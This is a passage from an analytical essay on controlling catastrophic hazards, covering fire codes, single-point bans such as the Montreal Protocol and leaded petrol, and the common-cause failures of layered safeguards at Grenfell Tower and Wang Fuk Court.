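Walls and candles both contribute to fire risk, but a city can control walls much more easily. A bricklayer builds a wall once, and an inspector can measure it before the owner moves in. It then separates two houses every night, even if both families are drunk or asleep. A rule about candles or hearths works only if people obey it every evening.

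Even if each household in the city with 20,000 hearths forgets to cover its fire only one night in a thousand, an average of twenty hearths will be uncovered each night, and they will be a different twenty the next night. A defective party wall stays defective until someone repairs it, so if one wall in a thousand is defective, inspectors can find those walls and make the owners fix them.

A ban on candles also takes away light, whereas a family can cook and sleep in a brick house much as it did in a wooden one. The main objection to brick is its price, and rising incomes or a subsidy can make it affordable. Owners who can afford brick may choose it without an inspector forcing them to, which is presumably why Frost and Jones could credit prosperity with so much of the change.

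One weakness of building rules is that they take effect more slowly than flame rules. A curfew can apply to every household the same night, while a rule about new houses leaves the old ones standing. If owners replace one in every hundred of the original houses each year, half will still be there after fifty years. A great fire speeds up replacement, but only by destroying the old buildings all at once.

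Inspection also has to be ongoing. Paterson complained that workmen in Glasgow drove wooden plugs into chimneys, which could make a good chimney dangerous. In nineteenth-century Hankou, people ignored the building codes, and obstructions filled the fire lanes.

Some useful rules fall between the two kinds. Chimneys need regular sweeping, but a city can license and supervise the sweeps, which is far more realistic than watching every hearth. Edinburgh, which had a few dozen sweeps to supervise, adopted strict licensing in 1848. Foul vents and chimneys caused 72 per cent of a sample of its fires in 1831, 43 per cent in 1851 and 29 per cent in 1911. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of fire increased, and the samples vary in size, so we can't infer from them how much licensing achieved.

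### What smoke alarms and sprinklers add

Once fires mostly stayed in one building, the remaining problem was to warn people and stop the fire before smoke filled the building. Alarms and sprinklers address this problem.

According to recent figures that the National Fire Protection Association compiled from American fire departments, the death rate per reported home fire is less than half as high with a working smoke alarm as without one. The difference is larger for sprinklers, with death rates per fire about 90% lower in buildings that have them. Sprinklers operate in roughly nine out of ten fires big enough to set them off. When they fail, it is most often because someone had shut the system off.

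These comparisons don't show that installing an alarm would halve a household's risk, because households with working alarms may also be richer, smoke less or live in newer homes. Buildings with sprinklers also tend to be newer, and often have fire doors and alarms that account for some of the difference. Unreported fires bias the figures the other way, making alarms look less effective than they are. If an alarm wakes somebody in time to put out a burning pan, nobody may report the fire.

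A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Around the end of the 1990s, researchers gave away about 20,000 smoke alarms in randomly chosen areas within poorer parts of inner London. Fire injuries did not fall measurably, mostly because few households installed the alarms and kept them working, so the result doesn't show that working alarms are useless. Like the curfew, a battery alarm relies on people to keep doing a small, dull task. Alarms wired to the mains and sprinklers fed from the main water supply depend less on the people they protect.

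### What happened in Los Angeles in January 2025

Great urban fires can still happen, although Barr (2018) described the problem as "all but solved". In January 2025, after months with almost no rain, winds of up to hurricane force drove fires into Pacific Palisades and Altadena, on opposite sides of Los Angeles. The fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and killed about thirty people, even though the area had a professional fire service, piped water, telephones and modern building codes. In the earlier arithmetic, wind and drought had pushed *R* back above 1, as embers flew over gaps that would have stopped an ordinary house fire.

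Pierce, Porse and colleagues (2026), in *Water Systems’ Wildfire Fighting Capacities and Expectations*, explain that some hydrants in Pacific Palisades ran dry because the fire demanded more water than the system was designed to supply. Many people had blamed mismanagement. Engineers size pipes and tanks for the day of highest ordinary demand plus the water needed to fight a fire in a building. Hydrants usually stand 500 to 800 feet apart, also for fighting building fires. Crews fighting fires across many blocks draw far more water for far longer, so the pressure falls. American standards require enough water for fires in buildings, but no standards cover the water a city needs for a large urban wildfire.

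Pierce and colleagues base this on a workshop of 42 experts, who strongly agreed that water systems can play only a limited part in fighting such fires. Water utilities, including the one that serves Los Angeles, were well represented, and they have an interest in lowering expectations of their systems. However, California's state agencies and the Fire Safety Research Institute reached similar conclusions in separate investigations.

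Better water systems may still be worthwhile. The workshop discussed backup power for pumps, stronger infrastructure and arrangements for neighbouring utilities to help each other, and some Californian cities have built dedicated water systems for large fires. But nobody at the workshop had a cost-benefit analysis of these options, and the participants disagreed about whether the state should set standards. A utility could spend heavily on larger pipes and still lose the neighbourhood. The same money might have protected more homes if owners had used it to replace vents that let embers in or to clear brush from around their walls.

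Since 2008, California has required new houses in its mapped high-risk areas to be built with more fire-resistant materials. Many of the houses that burned in Altadena were more than half a century old, so the rules had never applied to them.

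## When can one restriction be enough?

Single bans have almost eliminated several hazards that came from millions of places at once, although rules about candles and hearths did not end the great city fires. Drivers once burned leaded petrol in nearly every country, but they have not used it anywhere since 2021. Whether a ban can do this depends mostly on how many people have to obey it and what share of them do.

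### The arithmetic of many sources

Suppose a hazard has *N* sources, and each has the same chance *p* of starting a disaster in a given year. A ban gets a share *c* of them to stop completely, which leaves *N*(1 − *c*). Each of these gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1 − *p*. If they are independent, the chance that all of them do is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself once for every remaining source. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

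1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*(1 − *c*))

If 10,000 sources each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a disaster in a year, then without a ban they would start ten a year on average.

| Compliance | Sources left | Chance of a disaster within a year | The same, if hiding triples the danger of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | – |
| 90% | 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 99% | 100 | 9.5% | 26% |
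| 99.9% | 10 | 1% | 3% |

Even if 90% of people obeyed the restriction, which would normally count as success for a new law, a government would still face a 63% chance of disaster every year. It would need about 99.9% compliance to get that chance below 1%, or 99.99% with 100,000 sources.

If there are only ten sources, the risk is about 1% a year with no control. Limiting a hazard to ten holders therefore leaves the same risk as letting it spread to 10,000 and then getting 99.9% of them to give it up, and is probably much easier.

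Even a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. A ban that barely works is therefore not enough against a hazard that will last for generations, unless it allows time to develop something better.

Nobody knows *p* for most serious hazards, but the number of dangers still matters. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on how long civilisations are likely to last, multiplies the chances of surviving several independent threats in the same way. It assumes that, for each threat, every survival chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A civilisation would then have, on average, a one in two chance of surviving a single threat and a one in 32 chance of surviving five. These numbers are only an illustration, because the assumption reflects ignorance and doesn't describe any actual threat.

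A ban can also make the remaining sources more dangerous, because people who break it have to hide what they are doing. This may have happened with the pipes in Istanbul's barracks. If a ban removes 90% of the sources but triples the danger of the rest, the expected number of disasters falls from ten a year to three, and at least one disaster a year remains very likely. If hiding made the remaining sources ten times as dangerous, the ban would not reduce the expected number of disasters at all.

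### What the formula leaves out

In practice, some sources are more dangerous than others, and the people who mean harm are usually the least willing to obey. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sources account for nine of the ten disasters expected each year. If those 100 ignore the ban and everyone else obeys it, compliance is 99%, but the country can still expect nine disasters a year. If the government can identify those 100, however, it can remove nine-tenths of the danger by stopping them and leave the other 9,900 alone.

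Sources also copy one another. Someone who finds a way to do harm may publish it, and disasters then cluster as others use it. For the same average number of disasters, clustering produces more quiet years and a few far worse ones, so a run of quiet years is less reassuring than it would be if the sources were independent. Methods of evading a ban spread in the same way, so compliance that took years to build could collapse in months.

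The formula also counts a year as bad if it has even one disaster. That suits a city fire or an epidemic started on purpose, but not pollution, where each source adds a little harm. If 90% of cars stop burning leaded petrol, roughly 90% of the harm stops too. The bans on ozone-depleting chemicals, poisonous matches and leaded petrol all dealt with harm that adds up like this, so they could do a lot of good well before they reached 99.9% compliance. This makes them easier cases than a hazard where one failure is a catastrophe.

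### Five conditions that help a ban

A single restriction has the best chance when few people have to obey it, nearly all of them do, and the rest can't do much in secret. This suggests five conditions:

- *Few producers* make enforcement manageable. If ten factories supply 10,000 users, inspectors can watch the factories, and *N* is in effect ten.
- *An available substitute* raises compliance, because people who can get most of what they want in another way have less reason to cheat.
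- *Visible violations* let inspectors find the people who carry on, and leave them less time to do so in hiding.
- *Little legitimate need* keeps exemptions rare. Every exemption gives cheats something to pretend to be.
- *A step that no route can avoid* stops people from switching to a route the ban doesn't cover.

In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article, the historian Jack Blocker quotes a similar list for drugs by another historian, Ian Tyrrell. Tyrrell would look at how people produce a drug, how easily they can conceal it and what it does to them and to society. He also adds the drug's value to illegal traders, which matters because a profitable trade can pay for better hiding places and bribes.

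### How the ozone treaty worked

Refrigerators, spray cans, foams and fire extinguishers once released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty governments adopted in September 1987, restricts the production and trade of these chemicals. A fairly small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, whereas governments could not have policed hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

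Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of the chemicals it controls, according to a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figure cited in Connected to India's *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery*. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because the gases already in it last for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these gases over Antarctica has fallen since about 2000 by around a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* gives the end of 2026 as the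 date for the next one.

Several things helped the ban on production work. Chemical companies developed substitutes, although some of these were powerful greenhouse gases and needed limits of their own. Poorer countries got later deadlines and money from a fund. Several UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The treaty also forbids members to trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave non-members a reason to join.

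Scientists also kept measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Even if a factory hides its output from inspectors, its emissions are hard to hide because the gas spreads around the world and nobody is supposed to be making it.

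### Why match-makers gave up white phosphorus

White phosphorus made matches easy to strike, but it poisoned the workers who made them and caused their jawbones to decay, a condition known as phossy jaw. Howard Fischer, describing a review of cases in Zürich between 1867 and 1889, reports that symptoms began five years after patients started the work and that as many as 40% died.

Britain first tried to make the factories safer by requiring medical and dental records, among other precautions, but cases continued. *Phosphorus Necrosis in Manufacture of Fireworks*, an American bulletin from the 1920s, describes the rules as strict and unpopular with manufacturers and workers, and concludes that prohibition came to seem the only solution. Like rules about candles, safety rules in a match factory depend on tired people taking care every day, while a ban requires a manufacturer to change the recipe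 only once.

Safer matches already existed, but people kept buying the dangerous ones made with white phosphorus. According to Matchgirls1888, a website about London's match workers, the Salvation Army opened a factory in 1891 that used harmless red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wage. Bryant and May, a much larger company, bought it out after ten years. The company announced in 1901 that it would stop using white phosphorus.

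Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. In 1906 seven European countries signed a treaty at Berne that prohibited making, importing or selling them. The import ban mattered because without it, a country would have lost its match factories while people kept using imported matches. The treaty still spread slowly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* shows Canada joining in 1914, China in 1923 and Argentina in 1936.

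In 1912, the US Congress passed a tax that made matches containing poisonous phosphorus too expensive to sell. Inspectors enforced it, and chemists soon had a quick test to tell poisonous phosphorus from the safe kind. According to Matchpro, a collectors' archive, the Diamond Match Company had held the American patent on the best substitute. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911, under pressure from President Taft among others. If it had refused, the tax could have given it a monopoly, and its competitors would have had good reason to fight the law.

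These measures ended phossy jaw in match factories, which had been by far the most common source of the disease. But workers who made fireworks still developed it in the 1920s, because the law covered matches and not phosphorus itself.

### A century of leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to make engines run more smoothly. Every car that burned it emitted poisonous lead, but the lead went in before the petrol reached drivers, so governments could regulate refineries and importers rather than drivers. Anyone with the right equipment could test the petrol at a filling station.

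The ban still took decades to spread. The United States, China and India had stopped using leaded petrol in cars by 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign to end it elsewhere. Around then, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. Filling stations in Algeria, the last of these countries, stopped selling it in July 2021.

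UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) claims that the end of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. These figures can't be the effect of the last few countries giving it up, since most of the world's drivers had switched long before. Africanews (2021) reports that the dollar figure is an estimate from 2010. The benefits were surely large, but nobody measured them afterwards.

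Catalytic converters helped the ban a great deal. They remove other pollutants from exhaust but stop working if the fuel contains lead, so once carmakers fitted them, drivers had a selfish reason to buy unleaded petrol. Refineries had to invest in other ways of improving their fuel, and the poorest countries needed technical help. In many places small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because their engines are harder to switch.

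### What happened when America banned alcohol

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. Alcohol seemed to meet the condition of having few producers, and the ban worked against those producers. Blocker notes in Skeptic that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. The number of distilleries fell by 85%.

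But anyone with fruit, sugar and a jar can make alcohol, so closing the breweries didn't end the supply. Production moved to small stills and private homes. Bourbon Veach's *Wickersham Commission* (2025) repeats a government commission's count of 15,370 distilleries seized in 1929, most of which must have been tiny. The ban had replaced a limited number of producers that inspectors could find with thousands that were harder to find.

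There were too few Prohibition agents to search for alcohol effectively. *Temperance and Prohibition in America* (Aaron and Musto, 1981) reports that Congress paid for 1,500 agents in 1920, or about one for every 70,000 people. Agents also needed evidence that somebody was selling alcohol before they could search for it, so making it at home was fairly safe. The area of vineyards grew by 700% in five years. Some growers sold blocks of grape concentrate with a warning that the dissolved juice would turn into wine if left in a cupboard for twenty days.

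Industry also needed alcohol for antifreeze, cosmetics and dyes. Dummy perfume companies bought it legally and passed it to bootleggers. One federal prosecutor estimated that 60 million gallons ended up as drink in 1925, though Aaron and Musto suspect he exaggerated to get more money for enforcement.

Americans probably drank less during Prohibition. Aaron and Musto cite estimates that consumption fell by a third to a half. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes prohibition, prefers an estimate that purchases fell by 20%. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, finds only a modest effect and thinks consumption may even have risen. He suggests that bootleggers could evade the law cheaply and so didn't have to charge much more. That is hard to reconcile with the prices in Aaron and Musto, where beer cost six times as much in 1928 as in 1916, and whiskey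 four times as much.

Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, fell from 29.5 per 100,000 men in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929. Part of the drop came before national Prohibition. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) use differences between states to isolate Prohibition's effect, and estimate that it reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10–20%.

A result like this can be worthwhile when each drink adds to the harm, but it would be nearly useless against a hazard where one source is enough to cause disaster. In the example with 10,000 sources, a ban that removes half of them leaves the yearly chance of disaster above 99%.

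Because the alcohol trade had to be hidden, some of what people still drank became more dangerous. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes people selling adulterated and even poisonous alcohol. Drinkers also turned from beer towards spirits, which are easier to smuggle because the same amount of alcohol takes up less room. Aaron and Musto report that deaths from wood alcohol and denatured industrial alcohol stayed roughly level after peaking at 369 in 1920. But 1920 was the first year of the ban, and their source dates from 1927, so these deaths show only that the problem did not keep growing in the early years.

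Blocker argues that Prohibition kept its support despite poor enforcement until the Depression, and ended because voters then wanted jobs and the tax revenue from alcohol. If he is right, even a ban that people tolerate can be repealed for reasons unrelated to how well it works. A milder law might have lasted longer. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that partial prohibitions have since brought real health benefits with acceptable drawbacks and little enforcement.

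### Nuclear material as a mixed case

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making enough uranium for a bomb takes an enrichment plant, and making enough plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the used fuel. Every bomb depends on someone making one of these materials, and few organisations can. The other conditions are met less fully. Nuclear power stations also need enriched uranium, though usually at a much lower enrichment, and a determined state can put an enrichment plant underground.

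The record is mixed. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, but ten states have. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and Prus reports in *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* that the other nine states are all still improving theirs. Some of the knowledge also got past the controls when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and alliances with nuclear powers are part of the reason.

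*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world had 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. States without nuclear weapons owned about 4 tonnes of the uranium and 47 tonnes of the plutonium, all under international safeguards. Nearly all the rest of the uranium is not under safeguards. Of the 430 tonnes of plutonium that countries have set aside from weapons use, 165 tonnes are under safeguards or monitoring. Those 165 tonnes include 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably doesn't inspect at present.

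These stocks are so large that even a tiny failure matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the part that explodes, as roughly enough for a bomb. If guards secured 99.99% of the world's highly enriched uranium, the remaining 0.01% would be 124 kilograms, enough for about four bombs.

Countries have reported few thefts of material that could make a nuclear bomb. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the IAEA's database contains 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the missing material came from industrial or medical devices and could not make a nuclear bomb. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier total of 290 incidents that involved trafficking or malicious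 intent, of which twelve included enriched uranium and two included plutonium. The actual numbers may be higher, because countries report voluntarily and may not notice every theft.

Controlling the material has always depended on inspections, armed guards, careful accounting and export limits, and some of this support is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had relied on for official figures about their forces, expired in February 2026. Russia formally left an agreement to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium in October 2025. The United States had ended its own disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. If companies accept it, more sites and shipments will need guarding, and over half of the thefts in the IAEA's database happened during transport.

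## How much safety do extra layers add, and when do they fail together?

A thief who wants uranium has to get past fences, guards and the people who count the stock. Three mediocre safeguards can protect the uranium better than one excellent one if each catches thieves that the others miss. But they are hardly better than a single safeguard if one corrupt manager can defeat all three.

### What three imperfect layers can do

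Suppose a building has three layers of fire protection and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. Each further independent layer of the same quality divides the remaining risk by ten, which makes layers attractive to anyone who can't build a perfect safeguard.

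Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out the two extremes for ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If exactly the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, so using ten is no safer than using one.

Most real layers fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, because of *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or event defeats several layers at once. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil from all three engines because the same maintenance team had left the same small seals out of each one. The crew shut one engine down early, the other two stopped, and the plane landed only because the crew restarted the first. Three engines almost never fail independently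 on one flight.

Return to the building, and suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The rest of each layer's failures, 9% of the time, are still independent. The chance that all three layers fail is then about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107

This is more than ten times the risk with independent layers. The shared cause accounts for only one in ten failures of any single layer, so it looks minor to anyone who studies the layers one at a time, but it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cases where all the layers fail.

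| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers with a shared cause | 1.07% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same weakness | 1.01% |
| The same three, plus an independent layer that fails 30% of the time | 0.32% |
| The same three, with the shared cause half as common | 0.57% |

Adding more layers with the same weakness never brings the owner's risk below 1%. A much less reliable layer, which fails 30% of the time, cuts the risk by more than two-thirds if the shared cause doesn't affect it, so an owner who compared products only by failure rate would buy the wrong one.

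The shared fraction is hard to estimate. Engineers call it the beta factor, and for industrial equipment they often use values between about 1% and 10%, based partly on records of how pumps, valves and sensors have failed. Nobody has comparable records for safeguards against an AI catastrophe.

### Swiss cheese and nuclear reactors

The Swiss cheese picture of safeguards as stacked slices comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who distinguished two kinds of hole. *Active failures* are mistakes by people on the spot, such as a worker dropping a lit cigarette. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses created earlier by designers, managers or regulators, such as a decision to buy cheap netting, that can go unnoticed for years. In a 2000 article in the British Medical Journal, Reason stressed that the holes in real defences keep opening, closing and moving. For example, wedging a fire door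 open creates a hole in that layer.

The Swiss cheese model, which pictures defences as slices with holes, helps investigators look beyond the last person who made a mistake. But showing the slices as separate can suggest that their holes line up by chance, when a single management decision may have made aligned holes in several of them. Latent conditions, the weaknesses already present before an accident, are dangerous partly for this reason.

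Nuclear engineers have the most formal version of defence in depth. A group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels in 1996:

1. Prevent faults through cautious design and careful construction and operation.
2. Detect abnormal operation and correct it before it becomes an accident.
3. Control the kinds of accident the designers planned for, with emergency cooling and other safety systems.
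4. Limit a severe accident that goes beyond those plans, for instance by keeping the containment building intact.
5. Reduce the harm from any radioactive release, through evacuation and other measures outside the plant.

Level 1 is prevention, levels 2 to 4 are mostly response, and level 5 is resilience. At each level, planners have to assume that the earlier levels have failed, so an operator still needs an evacuation plan even if the reactor is very well built.

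Even so, one event can damage several levels of defence at once. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators or the equipment that distributed their electricity. The same disaster damaged roads and communications that officials needed for the evacuation. Three reactors melted down. One backup generator, which was in a separate building and cooled by air instead of seawater, kept working, and operators used it to keep two other reactors safe.

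### How Grenfell Tower's defences failed

In June 2017, a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. It started in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor kitchen, and the building had several defences against a fire like that. Concrete floors and walls separated the flats. Fire doors protected the lobbies and the only staircase. The fire brigade told residents elsewhere in the tower to stay in their flats, which kept the stairs free for firefighters.

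All of this depended on the fire staying in one flat. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, builders had covered the tower with panels that had a combustible plastic core. The flames climbed the panels and came back in through windows on many floors. Advice to stay put, which had worked in other towers, kept people in flats that were about to burn. The brigade took nearly two hours after the first emergency call to withdraw it. Many flat doors also let smoke through, some because they had no working device to close them.

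The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that companies selling the cladding and insulation had misled customers about how their products behaved in fire tests. Certification bodies did not catch this, and building control officers approved the work. The architects and contractors who chose the products each thought someone else was responsible for the products' safety. Several professionals had nominally checked the wall, but many of them relied on the same misleading documents and on one another, so their approvals added far less protection than independent checks would have.

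### One renovation, eight towers

On 26 November 2025, a fire spread through seven of the eight towers of Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate, and killed 168 people. The government published a judge-led committee's report on 29 October 2026 but blacked out passages that might affect criminal trials, according to the Information Services Department's *政府公開大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026). AP's *A year on, what to know about Hong Kong's deadly fire* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the renovation's main contractor, its consultant and seven people with offences including manslaughter and conspiracy to defraud. Those cases are still going on, and the committee's findings are not criminal verdicts.

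The contractor was repairing the outside of all eight towers while people lived in them. Scaffolding and netting surrounded the buildings, and foam boards covered the windows. The fire probably began when a cigarette lit paper on a low flat roof. Almost all the safeguards for keeping it small and letting people escape then failed.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Where the weakness came from |
|---|---|---|
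| Ban on smoking | Workers smoked on the scaffolding | The contractor didn't enforce it |
| Fire-retardant netting | Ordinary netting burned quickly | The contractor bought it and the consultant approved it |
| Space between towers | Embers crossed it and found more fuel | The contractor refused to renovate in phases |
| Protected staircases | Smoke came in through openings for workers | The contractor made them with the consultant's approval |
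| Fire alarms | They rang in time in only two of the seven burning towers | Somebody had switched off their power |
| Hydrants and hose reels | They had no water | Workers had drained the tank, and the pumps were off |
| Official checks | Inspectors missed or tolerated the hazards | They trusted the firms' paperwork |

The renovation had weakened all seven of these safeguards, so their failures were not independent. With independent failures and a one-in-ten chance of each, all seven would fail together one time in ten million.

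The power switch is the clearest common cause. RTHK's *Worker unaware fire alarms shut along with pumps* (2026) reports the testimony of an electrician for the property management company, who had helped the contractor drain the fire-service tanks. He told the inquiry he hadn't known that cutting power to the pumps would also affect the alarms in all eight towers. An engineer could have found the connection by following the wiring, even though alarms and hoses look like separate layers because one warns people and the other puts out flames.

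A working alarm might have saved many people. *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) describes a recording from 2.42 pm in which a man asks who set things alight by smoking. The netting caught fire at about 2.58 pm, and flames reached the roof in less than a minute. They climbed at up to ten metres a second, compared with eight metres a minute at Grenfell. Smoke filled the stairs almost at once. If a worker had set off a working alarm at 2.42, residents would have had about a quarter of an hour to get out. *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告* (吴, 2026) reports that police questioned 450 households and found that the alarm rang in time in only two towers.

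Several people could have noticed that the systems were off. Between 7 April 2025 and the day of the fire, a fire-equipment contractor sent the fire service 93 notices that the hydrant system was shut down, without once inspecting it. This figure comes from HK01's *宏福苑報告｜無檢查即簽消防系統關閉通知書 批中華發展不可原諒*. Another contractor found that the alarms were off in all eight towers but didn't switch them back on or tell the fire service. The committee thought it "almost certain" that the alarms would have worked if this contractor and the management company had done their jobs.

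HK01's *宏福苑報告｜消防處巡查執法欠妥善監管 缺危機意識致風險累積* reports that fire officers visited 26 times but never entered the pump room. They receive about 300,000 shutdown notices and similar documents each year, so they can check only a sample. After the Grenfell fire in London, they drew up plans for similar fires, but they didn't fully recognise that nets and foam boards could spread fire as Grenfell's cladding had.

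The Independent Checking Unit, the government body that supervised the renovation, was easier to fool. *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments* (Lai, 2026) reports that the unit warned firms before inspections, which gave them time to replace bad materials. According to AP, the contractor used one such warning to order fire-retardant nets for only the bottom of the scaffolding. The unit also accepted forged netting certificates sent through a messaging app, and it mishandled 46 complaints from residents, sometimes by sending them to the firms they were about. The Buildings Department could have found these weaknesses but had never audited this part of the unit's work.

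The committee also found that no department took effective ownership of residents' complaints, which "fell into a vacuum", according to The Straits Times' *Who is to blame for Hong Kong's deadly 2025 fire?* (2026). A senior fire official told the inquiry that the checking unit was responsible for complaints about netting, foam and stair openings, and the Labour Department for complaints about smoking, as The Standard's *FSD clarifies division of labor on Wang Fuk Court construction material complaints* reports. This division of work is reasonable if each department does its part and somebody looks at the whole.

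Both fires also revealed a mistaken assumption about where a fire starts or spreads. Two professors told the Hong Kong inquiry that local building rules deal mainly with fires inside a building, while this one began outside (Wong, 2026, *Wang Fuk Court fire result of ‘systemic failure’ in policy*). A designer could follow such rules carefully and still leave several layers exposed to the same event.

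Inquiries, like the chronicles of city fires, leave out the fires that safeguards stopped. Apps puts Hong Kong's fires at about ten thousand a year, and hardly any become disasters. The fires at Grenfell and Wang Fuk Court show how a common cause can defeat many safeguards, but not how often this happens.

### When another layer makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways and in which trouble spreads too fast for people to step in. Safety devices add more parts, and so more ways for parts to interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, designers added metal plates beneath the core as an extra precaution. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

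Layers can also hide faults. Everybody notices a building's fire alarm going off by mistake, but if it stops working, nobody may notice until there is a fire. Each backup lets the system tolerate silent failures in the other layers, so those failures can go unnoticed for longer. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, somebody had left valves closed in the backup feedwater system, which did no harm while the main pumps ran. When the main pumps stopped, the backup pumps started but their water couldn't get through, and operators took eight minutes to find out.

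In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a similar problem in the handling of American nuclear weapons. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was under attack. In January 1968 the bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and one of the bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, much as they would in a real attack, so a plane meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused one.

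In a 2004 article, Sagan asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. They might not, because any guard could be working with thieves. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a site with fifty guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one who would. Guards may also relax when they know others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

If people become less careful when others are also checking, much of the added protection can be lost. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of faults. If two more join and everyone becomes less careful, so that each misses 46%, the three together still miss about 10%, even if their mistakes are independent. The owner pays three salaries for the same protection and may believe that the inspectors together miss only 0.1%.

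These objections rest mostly on case histories. An extra layer that caused an accident is much easier to study than one that prevented an accident, so Perrow's and Sagan's cases can't show whether redundancy does more harm than good overall. But Wang Fuk Court closely fits Sagan's account of guardians who rely on each other.

### What safety engineers do about it

Safety engineers accept much of this and try to design around it. They separate layers physically and use different equipment or people for each. After the Eastern flight, rules for twin-engine jets on long ocean routes discouraged airlines from letting the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

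A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975 had a similar effect. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including many that controlled backup cooling for one of the reactors. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the fuel covered with water. American regulators later required plants to protect the cables of backup systems from a single fire, for instance with a wall that could resist it for three hours.

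The usual remedy for hidden faults is regular testing. Suppose an alarm breaks without warning about once every ten years. If somebody tests it every month and repairs it at once, it is out of order about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, that rises to about 5%. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is dead after ten years is 63%. But a test helps only if somebody has to act on the result. A contractor discovered the dead alarms at Wang Fuk Court, but that was not enough. A system that alerts people outside the building when it loses power is better still.

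Perrow's objection applies less to simple barriers. A brick wall between two houses has no moving parts and no operator, and it can't interfere with the fire alarm. The objection applies most to layers that need power, software or people's attention, particularly if they share controls.

People can be good backups too. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews watch each other's work and correct mistakes quickly. Sagan doubted that organisations guarding against very rare events could do as well. A carrier crew practises landings constantly and sees small errors every day, while a nuclear guard may never encounter a thief in an entire career. Surprise inspections and staged break-ins can make up for some of this, but they need continued funding even through decades without an incident.

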